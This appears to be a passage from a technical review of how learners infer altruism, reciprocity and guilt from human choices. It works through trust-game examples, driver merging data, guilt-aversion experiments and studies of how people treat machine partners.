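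A second test shows what can happen when an AI system acts on a bad estimate. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a kitchen based on Overcooked. One wanted to deliver soups, another to cook them, and the third to do both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' private rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI that pursued that chef's private reward plus the partner's multiplied by a weight, which they varied from −8 to 8.

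With the paper's best method and data from all three pairs, the partner did almost exactly as well as with an AI that knew the true rewards. The error in the partner's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the data came from one pair and 0.450 with one of the existing methods. Making that AI more altruistic did not help its partner and sometimes did harm.

This can happen when the AI wrongly infers that its partner does not want something. Suppose the AI can help finish a soup that is worth 10 to the chef it has replaced and 1 to its partner. The partner's altruism level towards that chef was −0.25, so she behaved as if the soup were worth 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.5 to her. If the AI mistakes this for her private reward, it concludes that she dislikes the soup. With a weight of 1 on her inferred reward, it still helps, because 10 − 1.5 is positive. With a weight of 8, the total is 10 − 12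 = −2, so it refuses, and she loses the 1 she would have gained because the AI gave more weight to her reward.

Separating altruism from private rewards prevents this error. But in the test, the remaining chef pursued only her own reward, regardless of how the AI treated her. A real chef might have been spiteful because of how her colleague behaved, and might have become friendlier with a helpful partner.

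### When altruism depends on the partner

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that a person's altruism level is the same whoever she is with. They say the assumption can be relaxed, but their theorem uses it to combine evidence from different groups. A reciprocal person is likely to violate it, because she will care more about people who have treated her well.

Suppose Ann still finds cooking a chore, with an x of −1, but Bob once did her a great favour. She puts a weight of 0.75 on his reward and 0.25 on Carol's. Cooking for Bob is then worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, and cooking for Carol is worth −1 + 1 = 0. A learner that assumes Ann puts the same weight, w, on both rewards solves x + 2w = 0.5 and x + 4w = 0. The table gives its answer, and the answers it would reach if Ann cared equally about both or more about Carol. Like the rest of the example, these are worked calculations, not published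 results.

| Ann's weight on Bob | Ann's weight on Carol | How often she cooks for Bob | How often she cooks for Carol | Inferred enjoyment of cooking | Inferred w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 62% | 50% | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 38% | 88% | −3 | 1.25 |

In every row, Ann dislikes cooking by the same amount and cares about both flatmates, with weights that average 0.5. The learner's answer always fits her behaviour perfectly. When she is closer to Bob, the learner infers that she enjoys cooking and is spiteful. When she is closer to Carol, it infers that she hates cooking and cares more about other people than about herself.

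The errors become visible when Ann's circumstances change. If she lived alone, she would cook 27% of the time, but a learner using the second row would predict 73%. If a third flatmate, Dan, valued a meal at 6 and Ann put a weight of 0.5 on his reward, she would cook for him 88% of the time, but the learner would predict 38%.

A better learner would give Ann a separate weight for each flatmate. It could estimate her weight on Bob by comparing days when he values a meal at 2 with days when he has already eaten and values it at 0. She would cook on 62% of the first kind of day and 27% of the second, which implies an x of −1 and a weight of 0.75. This works as long as her feelings about Bob stay the same. If they depend on whether he washed up yesterday, the learner has the same problem within a single relationship.

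### Drivers whose concern for others changes

Data from real drivers suggest that such changes can be fast. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated how much drivers cared about one another on a US highway. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between one's own reward and another person's as an angle φ:

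utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward.

Dividing by cos φ shows that this is an altruism weight of tan φ. A person at 0° is selfish, one at 45° counts both people's rewards equally, one at 90° counts only the other person's reward, and one at −45° wants to do better than the other person.

Schwarting and colleagues first used IRL to learn how drivers in general weigh features such as comfort and progress. They then predicted how the cars would move for different angles, assuming a Nash equilibrium, and looked for the angle that best matched each driver's actual path. They tested the predictions on 92 merges from a slip road into heavy traffic.

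| How the model treats the other driver | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| As an obstacle that stays in its lane | 1.00 |
| As a selfish player | 0.947 |
| As a player with a fixed orientation | 0.821 |
| As a player whose orientation can change | 0.753 |

Modelling drivers as having some concern for others improved the predictions much more than modelling them as selfish did. Letting that concern change during a merge reduced the error by a further 8%. In one merge, the driver already on the highway seemed selfish two seconds into the recording and left no gap. Three seconds later she dropped back to let the other car in, and her estimated orientation became more generous. Once the other car had merged, she closed the gap and seemed selfish again.

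Her basic attitude to other people is unlikely to have changed twice in a few seconds. She may have responded to something the other driver did, such as waiting or pushing in, or she may have decided that a collision was becoming too likely. An orientation that can change at any time will account for whatever the reward function leaves out, so a better prediction does not show that her altruism changed.

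Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the highway. This would be surprising if orientation were a fixed trait, because the same person merges and then, minutes later, lets others in. A driver whose lane is about to end may just have more to lose by waiting. If the learned rewards understate that loss, she will look competitive.

The estimates are also informative only when the cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was inaccurate before the cars interacted, approached the right value while they did, and drifted away afterwards. A self-driving car deciding whether another driver will let it in may therefore learn little about that driver until the merge has begun.

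### Weights that respond to what others do

A learner can let the weight a person puts on another player's payoff change only for a stated reason. Charness and Rabin model a simple form of reciprocity by subtracting a fixed amount from this weight if the other player has misbehaved. This uses the same number in every game where someone misbehaves, rather than a separate reward for each history.

For example, suppose B normally puts a weight of 0.4 on A's payoff when he is ahead. He then prefers 8 for each of them to 12 for himself and nothing for A, because any weight above 1/3 is enough. If A has misbehaved and his weight falls by 0.3, to 0.1, he takes the 12 but would not pay to hurt her, because the weight is still positive. If it falls by 0.8, to −0.4, he would pay to reduce her payoff.

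Charness and Rabin found evidence of both reactions. Participants became less willing to sacrifice for someone who had refused to make a fair sacrifice, and more likely to harm someone who had acted selfishly. But kind acts had little effect in their games. Some researchers, including Rabin in 1993, had attributed some generosity to gratitude, but Charness and Rabin argue that this generosity is mostly just as strong when people have nothing to be grateful for.

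If this is generally true, a learner that has only seen people treat each other well could predict their behaviour accurately with a fixed weight on others' payoffs, but its predictions would be wrong when someone behaved badly. In the trust experiment in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, second movers cooperated more often when the first mover had chosen to trust them, which suggests that kindness can matter too. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found significant positive reciprocity in one simple game.

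Explaining B's behaviour in the trust game requires an effect of kindness. A does not misbehave by trusting B or in the control, so Charness and Rabin's formula gives her payoff the same weight in both. The designers could add a bonus to this weight for kind acts. With β = 1, B's sharing rates of 80% after Trust and 20% in the control imply weights of 0.45 and 0.22, so a bonus of 0.23 explains the difference. If B otherwise puts no weight on a richer person's payoff, reducing the weight by more than 1/3 for unkind acts would also make him reject 2 out of 10. With both changes, the formula fits all three of his choices.

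The modeller still has to decide which acts count as kind or unkind. Charness and Rabin's simple formula doesn't specify this, and they also develop a more complicated model in which players withdraw goodwill from people who are being unfair. Whether an act is kind depends on what else the other player could have done, as with low offers in the ultimatum game, so the learner has to record those alternatives too.

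Even a perfect record of A's acts and alternatives leaves out what B thinks A expects. Suppose the learner estimates the effect of Trust in a town where Bs think A puts the chance of sharing at one half, then applies the estimate in a town where Bs think she puts it at three quarters. A's act, her alternatives and all the payoffs are the same in both towns, so the learner predicts the same rate of sharing. With β = 1, the actual rates depend on B's motive.

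| B's motive | Sharing in the first town | Prediction for the second town | Actual sharing in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, with a Y of 0.22 | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| Guilt aversion, with a θ of 0.8 | 31% | 31% | 69% |

The learner overestimates the reciprocal B by 22 percentage points and underestimates the guilt-averse B by 38 points. It could estimate a new bonus for Trust in each town, but B's motives would be the same as before, and the bonus would be wrong again as soon as people's expectations changed.

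## Can reciprocity and guilt be measured when beliefs are hidden?

B's choices alone are not enough to measure how strong his guilt or reciprocity is, because both motives depend on q, the probability he thinks A assigns to his choosing Share. A guilt-averse B shares if θq is above 1/2, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt. He would share if he were very sensitive to guilt but thought A considered sharing unlikely (θ = 2, q = 0.3), and also if he were much less sensitive but thought she considered it very likely (θ = 0.6, q = 0.9).

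This is an identification problem, so more data of the same kind would not solve it. Suppose B shares 80% of the time after Trust and the learner knows that β is 1. The learner can infer that B gets a psychological benefit from sharing worth 5.39, which is 1.39 more than the 4 he gives up. But it cannot determine how much of this benefit comes from his sensitivity and how much from his beliefs.

| Probability of Share that B thinks A expects (q) | θ if he is purely guilt-averse | Y if he is purely reciprocal |
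|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value fits | 0.19 |
| 1/4 | 2.69 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| 3/4 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

All the values in the table fit B's behaviour perfectly, but they lead to different predictions once his beliefs change. If B learned that A put the chance of him sharing at one half, he would share 21% of the time with a θ of 0.67 and almost always with a θ of 2.69.

### Asking people what others expect

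Researchers can simply ask B what he thinks A expects, as Charness and Dufwenberg did in their 2006 experiment on promises. A could opt out, which paid each player $5, or let B decide. B could then take everything, or accept less and roll a die that paid A $12 five times out of six. Bs were asked how likely As had thought it was that B would roll. In the version without messages, the average answer was 54.2% among Bs who rolled and 39.6% among those who did not.

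Guilt aversion predicts this gap, but so does the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Suppose half of all Bs are altruists who would share regardless of what A expected, and the other half care only about money. The altruists assume that most people share and that A knows this, so they report a q of 0.7. The selfish Bs assume the opposite and report 0.4. A learner that treated these answers as accurate could explain every choice by giving everyone a θ of 1, although nobody in the example feels guilt.

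Charness and Dufwenberg raised this possibility themselves. Projecting one's own intentions onto others can be rational. If B knows little about other people, his own preferences are some evidence about theirs, and Vanberg showed in 2010 that rational people would therefore report beliefs correlated with their preferences.

*Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2019) found signs of projection in a large Danish experiment. Players who took the selfish option were more likely to think that others expected it of them, as guilt aversion predicts. But this relationship was very strong among players who said they had simply chosen the highest payoff for themselves. If they were telling the truth, others' expectations did not affect their choice, so their choice or their selfishness must have affected the beliefs they reported. The reported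 beliefs were also imprecise, and 93% of them were multiples of 5 or 10.

### Telling people what others expect

Experimenters can avoid projection by telling B what A expects before B chooses. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) reports three experiments that did this with 455 Scandinavian students. The experimenters asked the players who stood to receive money to guess what the others would do, and rewarded accurate guesses. They then showed each guess to the player deciding how to treat the guesser.

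The guessers did not know that anyone else would see their guesses, and the deciders knew this. Otherwise a guesser who thought that people were guilt-averse would have had a reason to exaggerate.

In the first experiment, one player divided 120 Swedish kronor between himself and a stranger, who had made no earlier move. In the second, a player could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and the receiver chose how much to return. The third repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game.

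| Experiment | Deciders in the analysis | Average guess | What deciders did | Correlation between guess and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 84 | 32% given | 24% given | −0.08 |
| Returning money | 88 | 41% returned | 43% returned | 0.09 |
| Rolling the die | 44 | 43% roll | 61% rolled | −0.07 |

In the third experiment, the gap that Charness and Dufwenberg had found disappeared. The average guess was 41.6% for Bs who rolled and 45.7% for those who did not. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that guilt aversion had little or no effect on these students and that projection may explain the earlier results.

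Guilt could have been present but hidden in the second and third experiments, because reciprocity and guilt respond to expectations in opposite ways and might have cancelled out. This cannot have happened in the first experiment, because the recipients had done nothing that the other player could repay. A rough 95% confidence interval for the three correlations combined runs from −0.14 to 0.13, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

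But moderate guilt might not have produced any relationship in the first two experiments, because a player had to give up one krone to reduce the other's disappointment by one krone. As with the traveller's tip, this is worthwhile only if θ is above 1, so someone with a θ of 0.7 would keep the money whatever the other player expected. In the third experiment, helping cost less relative to what the other player stood to gain, so a lower θ could have affected choices, but that experiment had only 44 pairs.

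### Assuming that expectations are correct

A learner could avoid measuring beliefs by assuming that everyone's expectations match what people do. If Bs share 80% of the time, it sets q to 0.8 and infers a θ of 0.84 if they are guilt-averse, or a Y of 0.35 if they are reciprocal. If guilt-averse Bs actually think that A expects them to share half the time, their true θ is 1.35, so the learner underestimates it by more than a third.

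*Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) tested this assumption against stated and disclosed beliefs. The participants came from a representative panel of Dutch households. In a game like the one between A and B, a proposer either ended the game or let a responder choose between two outcomes. Two bystanders also received money but made no decisions. The payoffs varied across hundreds of games.

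One group of 1,078 responders made their choices and then stated what they thought the proposer expected. Another 540 saw a real proposer's expectations before choosing. Bellemare and colleagues then estimated θ, the amount responders would pay to avoid letting a proposer down by €1.

| Source of the expectations | Estimated θ, ignoring projection | Estimated θ, allowing for projection |
|---|---|---|
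| Responders stated them | 1.43 | 0.39 |
| Responders saw the proposers' own answers | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| The model assumed they were correct | 0.66 | Not applicable |

When the team took stated beliefs at face value, they estimated that people would pay €1.43 to spare someone €1 of disappointment. They then allowed for projection by letting each person's stated beliefs depend on their guilt aversion. The estimate fell to €0.39, which was no longer significantly different from the estimate for responders who had seen the proposers' expectations.

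The estimate made by assuming that expectations were correct lies between the two corrected values, even though that assumption was false. Proposers' expectations often differed greatly from what responders did in the same game. Proposers expected responders to pay attention mainly to their own money, and these expectations did not vary significantly with how much the proposer stood to gain. But responders thought proposers expected them to consider the proposer's gain.

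Bellemare and colleagues consider the equilibrium assumption a good first approximation for the average person. That may be because errors in different directions partly cancelled out across many games. A system that deals with one particular A and B would not benefit from this averaging.

Even a correct estimate of θ doesn't determine what a new group will do, because guilt can make expectations self-fulfilling. In the trust game with θ = 0.84 and β = 1, there is one equilibrium in which 80% of Bs share and everyone expects 80% to share, and another in which only 2% share and everyone expects 2% to share.

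### Guilt or just concern for the other player?

The Dutch responders who saw the proposers' expectations appeared guilt-averse, while the Scandinavian students did not seem to respond to expectations. The two studies tested different things, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

Ellingsen and colleagues looked for a relationship between expectations and generosity. In the Dutch model, guilt is the only reason a responder has to give up money for someone else. The guilt term multiplies what the proposer expects by the amount at stake for her, so it can also capture a concern for her payoff that is unrelated to her expectations. In the trust game, the guilt B avoids by sharing is worth 8θq, and a fixed altruism weight w makes sharing worth an extra 8w. An altruist with a w of 0.4 therefore behaves the same as someone with a θ of 0.8 who thinks A puts the chance of sharing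 at one half.

Bellemare and colleagues found no sign that responders would pay to avoid letting bystanders down. This is some evidence against general altruism, because an altruist should care about bystanders too. But responders might have cared specifically about the proposer. Adding a separate altruism weight for the proposer would help test this, because telling responders about different expectations should change the effect of guilt but not of altruism.

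### Setting limits without knowing beliefs

Bellemare and Sebald developed a method for measuring reciprocity and guilt without data on beliefs or the assumption that beliefs are correct. It relies on a property they call invariance, which is that reciprocity and guilt cannot affect B's choice if that choice makes no difference to A's payoff.

1. Write the value to B of sharing instead of keeping as −4 plus a psychological benefit. The benefit is 4Y(7 − 4q) if he is reciprocal and 8θq if he is guilt-averse.
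2. Change the game so that A receives 8 whatever B does. He can no longer treat her kindly or let her down, so the psychological benefit is zero for every q. He might simply choose between 9 and 8 for himself.
3. Use these choices to measure how consistent he is. If he takes the extra unit 73% of the time, β is 1.
4. Go back to the original game. If he shares 80% of the time there, the psychological benefit must be 5.39.
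5. Consider every possible belief. As q goes from 0 to 1, the reciprocity benefit falls from 28Y to 12Y, so Y is between 0.19 and 0.45. The guilt benefit rises from 0 to 8θ, so θ is at least 0.67 but has no upper limit.

The limits are the extremes in the table at the start of this section. Without the changed game, β could have any value, so any Y above 1/7 could explain why B shares 80% of the time.

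There is an upper limit on how sensitive to reciprocity B must be to explain why he shares, because A's trust is kind whatever she expects. But B might think A expects almost nothing, and then only an enormous sensitivity to guilt could explain his sharing, so the sensitivity to guilt required has no upper limit.

The method assumes that people are equally consistent in both kinds of game. Bellemare and Sebald tested this by inviting some of their Danish participants back to play games in which they could not affect the other player's payoff. Self-declared selfish and reciprocal players made mistakes at similar rates, and using the new data hardly changed the results.

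### What the Danish experiment found

The main Danish experiment had 2,155 participants, of whom 1,832 played as B. Each played one of 203 games. In 200 of them, B's choice did not affect A's payoff, and the other three measured reciprocity and guilt. In those three, A could take 45 kroner and leave B with 30, or let B decide. B could then take 210 and leave A with 30, or take 150 and leave her with more. The generous option always cost B 60 kroner, but A's gain from it differed between the three games.

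| A's gain from the generous option | Bs who chose the selfish option | Lowest possible θ | Possible strength of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kroner | 47.9% | 2.14 | 0.012 to 0.018 |
| 60 kroner | 41.3% | 1.13 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| 90 kroner | 34.5% | 0.79 | 0.004 to 0.007 |

The reciprocity values are per krone and are based on a slightly different measure of kindness, so they cannot be compared with Y in the trust game.

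Bellemare and Sebald consider the estimates of guilt implausibly high. According to the first row, people would pay at least 2.14 kroner to avoid letting someone down by 1 krone. The published version, *Measuring Belief-dependent Preferences without Data on Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2023), puts the figure at 3 kroner or more in some games. Using participants' stated beliefs gave a higher estimate of 8.36 in the first game. Bellemare and Sebald suggest that the guilt model does not describe most of these people, and only about 3% of Bs in the three games selected not wanting to disappoint the other player as their reason.

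The payoffs make such high values hard to avoid. In the first game, a B who chose the generous option gave up 60 kroner and could spare A at most 30 kroner of disappointment. If he chose it deliberately and only out of guilt, his θ had to be at least 2. The thresholds in the other two games were 1 and 0.67, and each estimate is slightly above its threshold.

The estimates stay close to the thresholds partly because the Bs were divided. At least 96% of the players who said they had maximised their own payoff took the selfish option in each game, compared with fewer than 10% of those who cited reciprocity, guilt or unequal payoffs. The main analysis gives everyone the same preferences. If players make few mistakes and split almost evenly, such a model implies that each of them is nearly indifferent, so the psychological benefit of the generous option must be close to its cost of 60 kroner.

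Multiplying each lowest θ by A's gain recovers these benefits, which are 64, 68 and 71 kroner. They rise by only a tenth while A's gain triples. Under both guilt and reciprocity, the benefit should also have tripled if people's sensitivity and beliefs had stayed the same. Because it didn't, the estimates of both motives fall sharply from one game to the next. Bellemare and Sebald interpret the fall in reciprocity as a sign that it matters less relative to self-interest when people can be kinder. But a B who simply felt good about choosing the generous option, however much it helped A, would produce a similar pattern.

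### Tight limits do not confirm the motive

The limits on reciprocity are narrow because A's decision to let B choose was very kind whatever A expected. B received 30 kroner if A opted out and at least 150 if A did not. A's kindness was therefore between 60 and 90 kroner for every possible belief, so the upper limit on reciprocity is 1.5 times the lower one.

This range depends on what B regards as a fair payoff. If he compares what A gives him with the average of her two options, as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger assume, the limits in the table apply. If the fair payoff could be anywhere between the two options, the lower limits halve and the upper limits disappear. So for reciprocity, Bellemare and Sebald recommend that researchers focus on how people judge what is fair rather than on measuring their beliefs.

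The analysis also assumes that any generosity beyond random error is reciprocity, or guilt in the guilt model. A's alternative was the same in all three games, so the games do not show whether Bs would have been less generous if A had been less kind. Bs with a fixed altruism weight would also appear significantly reciprocal.

Participants' explanations provide some support. Across the three games, 34% said they wanted to be nice to someone who had been nice enough to let them decide, 35% said they had maximised their own payoff, and 16% said they wanted to reduce the difference in payoffs. But they gave these reasons after choosing, and repaying kindness may sound better than some of the alternatives. When Bellemare and Sebald analysed only the participants who had cited reciprocity, the limits rose to between 0.019 and 0.028 in the first game.

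### Why an earlier Dutch study found the opposite

In *Learning about a Class of Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information on Beliefs*, Bellemare and Sebald (2011) used an earlier version of the method on a representative Dutch sample and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found significant guilt aversion but little reciprocity. People would pay at least €0.08 to avoid letting someone down by €1, and the minimum was higher for men (€0.16) and highly educated people (€0.14).

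The figure of €0.08 is deliberately cautious. The simplest estimate was €0.88, but it is exaggerated because it uses the tightest limit from hundreds of games. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to €0.48, and €0.08 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The Dutch and Danish figures are both minimums, so they do not contradict each other. A person with a θ of 3 would be consistent with both, although such a value is hard to believe.

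The difference in reciprocity is harder to attribute to statistics. The Dutch limits were 0.016 to 0.020 per euro. Converted to euros at about 7.45 kroner each, the Danish limits would be about 0.18 to 0.27 in the first game and 0.06 to 0.10 in the third.

Differences between the games may explain much of this. In Denmark, B gained at least 120 kroner when A let him decide. In the Dutch games, B would have received €28 on average if A had opted out, but only about €17 or €19 if she let him decide. Letting B decide therefore often left him worse off, so a reciprocal B would have had less kindness to return and sometimes unkindness to punish.

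The Dutch experiment also varied what each player would receive if A opted out. A's kindness depends on how much B would have received otherwise, so this is a better test of reciprocity than the Danish experiment, in which kindness did not vary. Neither amount had a significant effect on what Bs chose, so they did not seem to respond to A's kindness.

Messages may have made guilt more important in the Netherlands. Before A decided, B could send her a message saying which option he would choose. Danish participants could not do this. Such a message can raise A's expectations and make B feel guilty about breaking his word. Neither study varied these features separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The Dutch model also had no altruism term, so altruism could explain the finding of guilt, just as it could explain the finding of reciprocity in Denmark.

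### An experiment that would separate the motives

No published IRL method combines these remedies, but the trust game illustrates what such a method would need. The learner could first estimate β from choices that do not affect A. It could then observe B in both the trust game and the control version, where A has no choice, and tell B each time what A expects. The following rates are a worked example in which B's β is 1.

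| What B knows A expects | Sharing after Trust | Sharing in the control |
|---|---|---|
| A one in four chance of Share | 69% | 17% |
| A three in four chance of Share | 83% | 50% |

In the control, there is no kindness to return, so only guilt can make B respond to what A expects. The increase in B's sharing rate from 17% to 50% implies a θ of 0.4. B shares more often than guilt alone would explain, which implies a fixed altruism weight of 0.2. The additional sharing after Trust must then come from reciprocity, and the rates in the first row imply a Y of 0.1.

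The second row also implies a Y of 0.1. The learner can use this to check its model, because it has four rates and only three unknowns. A difference between the two values of Y would have shown that the model was missing something. In the Danish experiment, by contrast, each game on its own gave one rate of selfish choice, which could fit either motive.

The learner needs both sources of variation. With data from only the trust game, where B shares slightly more when A expects more, it could infer that guilt had a stronger effect than reciprocity but not how much of either B had, because altruism could also explain part of his sharing. With data from both versions but no information about B's beliefs, it could not separate reciprocity from a change in those beliefs.

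Even with 100 choices from one person in each of the four situations, the estimate of θ would have a margin of error of about ±0.16. Collecting one choice from each of 400 people would be easier, but the Danish results show how misleading it can be to treat a mixed population as one person.

Telling B what A expects could also have side effects. If A trusts B even though she thinks there is only a one in four chance that he will share, he may conclude that she is generous, since a selfish A would have opted out. He might then reward her character rather than her kindness. And if people know that the system will pass on their expectations, they may exaggerate them.

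Other ways to find out what people believe are at an early stage. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that ordinary choices cannot identify a person's beliefs about a situation unless we assume that the rewards are worth the same to them however the situation turns out. He proposes adding a related event in which the person has no further stake, and inferring the original beliefs from their beliefs about that event. This might help when B's feelings about A interfere with his answers, but the method is general and would still have to be adapted to beliefs about what another player expects.

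Salonia's *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* infers such preferences from people's choices about which options to have available later. His examples concern people whose own beliefs affect their well-being, such as patients who avoid medical tests. In the trust game, one could similarly ask B whether he wants to be trusted at all, because someone who shares only to avoid guilt may prefer not to be trusted.

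### Software that solves psychological games

Once a learner has estimated θ and Y, it needs a solver for psychological games to predict how people with these motives would behave in a new game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues built a prototype in 2024 as an extension of PRISM-games, a program that checks whether systems with several decision-makers behave as intended. They knew of no earlier software that computed equilibria of psychological games.

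The solver assumes that everyone's beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so it replaces each belief in a utility function with the actual probability of the corresponding action. It then goes through the sets of actions that players might use and checks whether any probabilities make all the actions in a set equally good and at least as good as the actions outside it. In games with several stages, it starts at the last stage and works backwards.

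For a B with a θ of 0.8, all three possible sets of actions are consistent. If he always shares, q is 1 and sharing is best. If he always keeps the money, q is 0 and keeping it is best. If he sometimes shares and sometimes keeps it, he must be indifferent, so q is 0.625.

The software usually looks for the equilibrium with the highest total utility, which here is the one where A trusts and B always shares. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to know how well a system could work, but using it in a learner to predict behaviour means assuming that people have already settled on the best outcome available to them.

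The assumption of correct beliefs also rules out much of what happened in the experiments, such as the Dutch proposers and responders misjudging each other. In an equilibrium with correct beliefs, B also learns nothing about A's expectations from her decision to trust him, because he already knows them.

A learner would have to run the solver many times during inference. Bellemare and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they assumed correct beliefs. For each value of θ they considered, they computed the equilibrium probability of each choice in every game, compared it with the actual choices and adjusted θ. This was manageable because only the responder's choice mattered and she had two options. The computation would be much harder with more players, more stages or several equilibria.

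### Giving artificial agents a measured amount of guilt

Designers who add guilt to an artificial agent's reward usually choose its weight by hand. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead estimated the weight from public data on 40 people. These people had repeatedly chosen between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, while reporting how happy they felt.

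The weight, 1.118, was how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Pairs of agents then trained on a similar task. An agent that chose the lottery received a penalty equal to the weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average.

| Weight on guilt | How often agents chose the safe payment |
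|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |

People chose the safe payment 48.4% of the time when their choice also affected a partner, so the agents with the estimated weight came closest. But the estimate had a standard error of 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to 16. The data were therefore compatible with no guilt, with many times the estimated amount, and even with the opposite of guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant and describe the weight as a starting assumption, not a confirmed effect.

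The close match is probably a coincidence. The estimated weight measures a change on a happiness scale from 0 to 100 for each bad result, while the penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoffs. Nothing in the method justifies using a number from one scale on the other. The team also trained the agents only once for each weight, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

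Even if the weight were precise, matching one overall rate would not show that the agents had a human sense of guilt. People might choose the safe payment because they dislike risk or care about the partner's money. The penalty also does not depend on what the partner expects. An agent would receive the same penalty for an unlucky lottery whether its partner had counted on the money or expected nothing.

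## How should a system act on reciprocal motives it has inferred?

Suppose a system has watched B deal with other people and has correctly inferred how strong his reciprocity and guilt are. It could use this knowledge to predict how B will treat it, or to make choices for him. But B may not feel the same towards a machine as he does towards a person. If the system acts for him, its designers have to decide whether it should do everything his motives would lead him to do, including hurting people who have treated him badly.

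### Who receives the machine's money?

If a machine plays A's part and B keeps the money, he may not have taken it from anyone. Most experiments leave this unclear. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings.

They then varied this in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the US, 899 of whom made decisions. Some divided money with a passive partner. Others played a game like the one between A and B, in which the first mover either chose a fixed outcome or let the participant pick between two other outcomes. The machine's moves imitated those of human first movers.

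| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | How often participants shared | Weight on the partner's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14.5% | About 0 |

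The weights come from Charness and Rabin's formula, in which B shares after Trust if his weight on A's payoff is above 1/3. A weight of 0.35 is just enough for him to share when A is a person, but at 0.25 he would keep the money when A is a machine, even though the machine's share would go to a person.

This experiment is better evidence that concern for the other player depends on who gets the money than that reciprocity does. A kind first move by a person added 0.13 to the weight, and this increase disappeared when no person received the machine's earnings. But an unkind move by a person also added 0.10, so only 0.03 of the increase depended on whether the move was kind. Von Schenk and colleagues interpret the increase after unkind moves as general goodwill.

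They also sorted participants into types, and classified 11% as spiteful with human partners but 55% with machine partners whose earnings went to nobody. "Spiteful" is misleading in the machine case, because taking money that nobody else would receive harms no one. A learner that pooled B's dealings with people and machines could make the same mistake and infer that he dislikes other people doing well.

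B's beliefs about the money also matter. Among participants who received no information, 42% said afterwards that nobody got the machine's earnings. In a separate group of 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play, only 18% thought so. The players may have preferred a belief that made it easier to keep the money.

### When a machine decides for a person

Machines often act for someone who bears the consequences. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT sometimes made a participant's decisions, but the participant still received the payoff. In the main experiment, 2,905 participants played five games. They trusted a human decision-maker 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 56% of the time with a human decision-maker and 49% of the time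 with ChatGPT.

Second movers returned 2.35 on average when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, and 2.55 when a person had. This drop is small compared with the earlier trust experiment, where second movers cooperated only about half as often after a coin toss as after a voluntary choice. The games differ, but people seem to have treated ChatGPT's move more like a person's choice than like a coin toss. An index of reciprocity across the games fell only from 0.63 to 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

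The effect of a machine partner also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared trust games in the US and Japan. Second movers could give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first mover with nothing. In the US, 75% cooperated with a person who had trusted them, but only 34% cooperated with an AI. In Japan the rates were 66% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

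Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI, in this game or in a prisoner's dilemma, rated their guilt at 0.7 out of 6 in the US and 2.5 in Japan. The American result fits the title of a paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. The ratings leave out people who cooperated, who may have done so to avoid feeling guilty. The Japanese data are from 2021 and the American data are older, so attitudes may have changed since chatbots became common.

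### Less generosity, but similar strategy

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 results from 146 studies in which a human and a machine partner performed equally well. It measured each difference in people's responses to the two partners in standard deviations.

| Type of response | Studies | Difference with a machine partner | 95% confidence interval |
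|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving money away | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

If prosocial behaviour follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.65 means that the average person with a human partner was more prosocial than about 74% of people with a machine partner. Strategic choices differed little. This suggests that a learner's inferences about B's strategic reciprocity may carry over to machines better than its inferences about his generosity or guilt.

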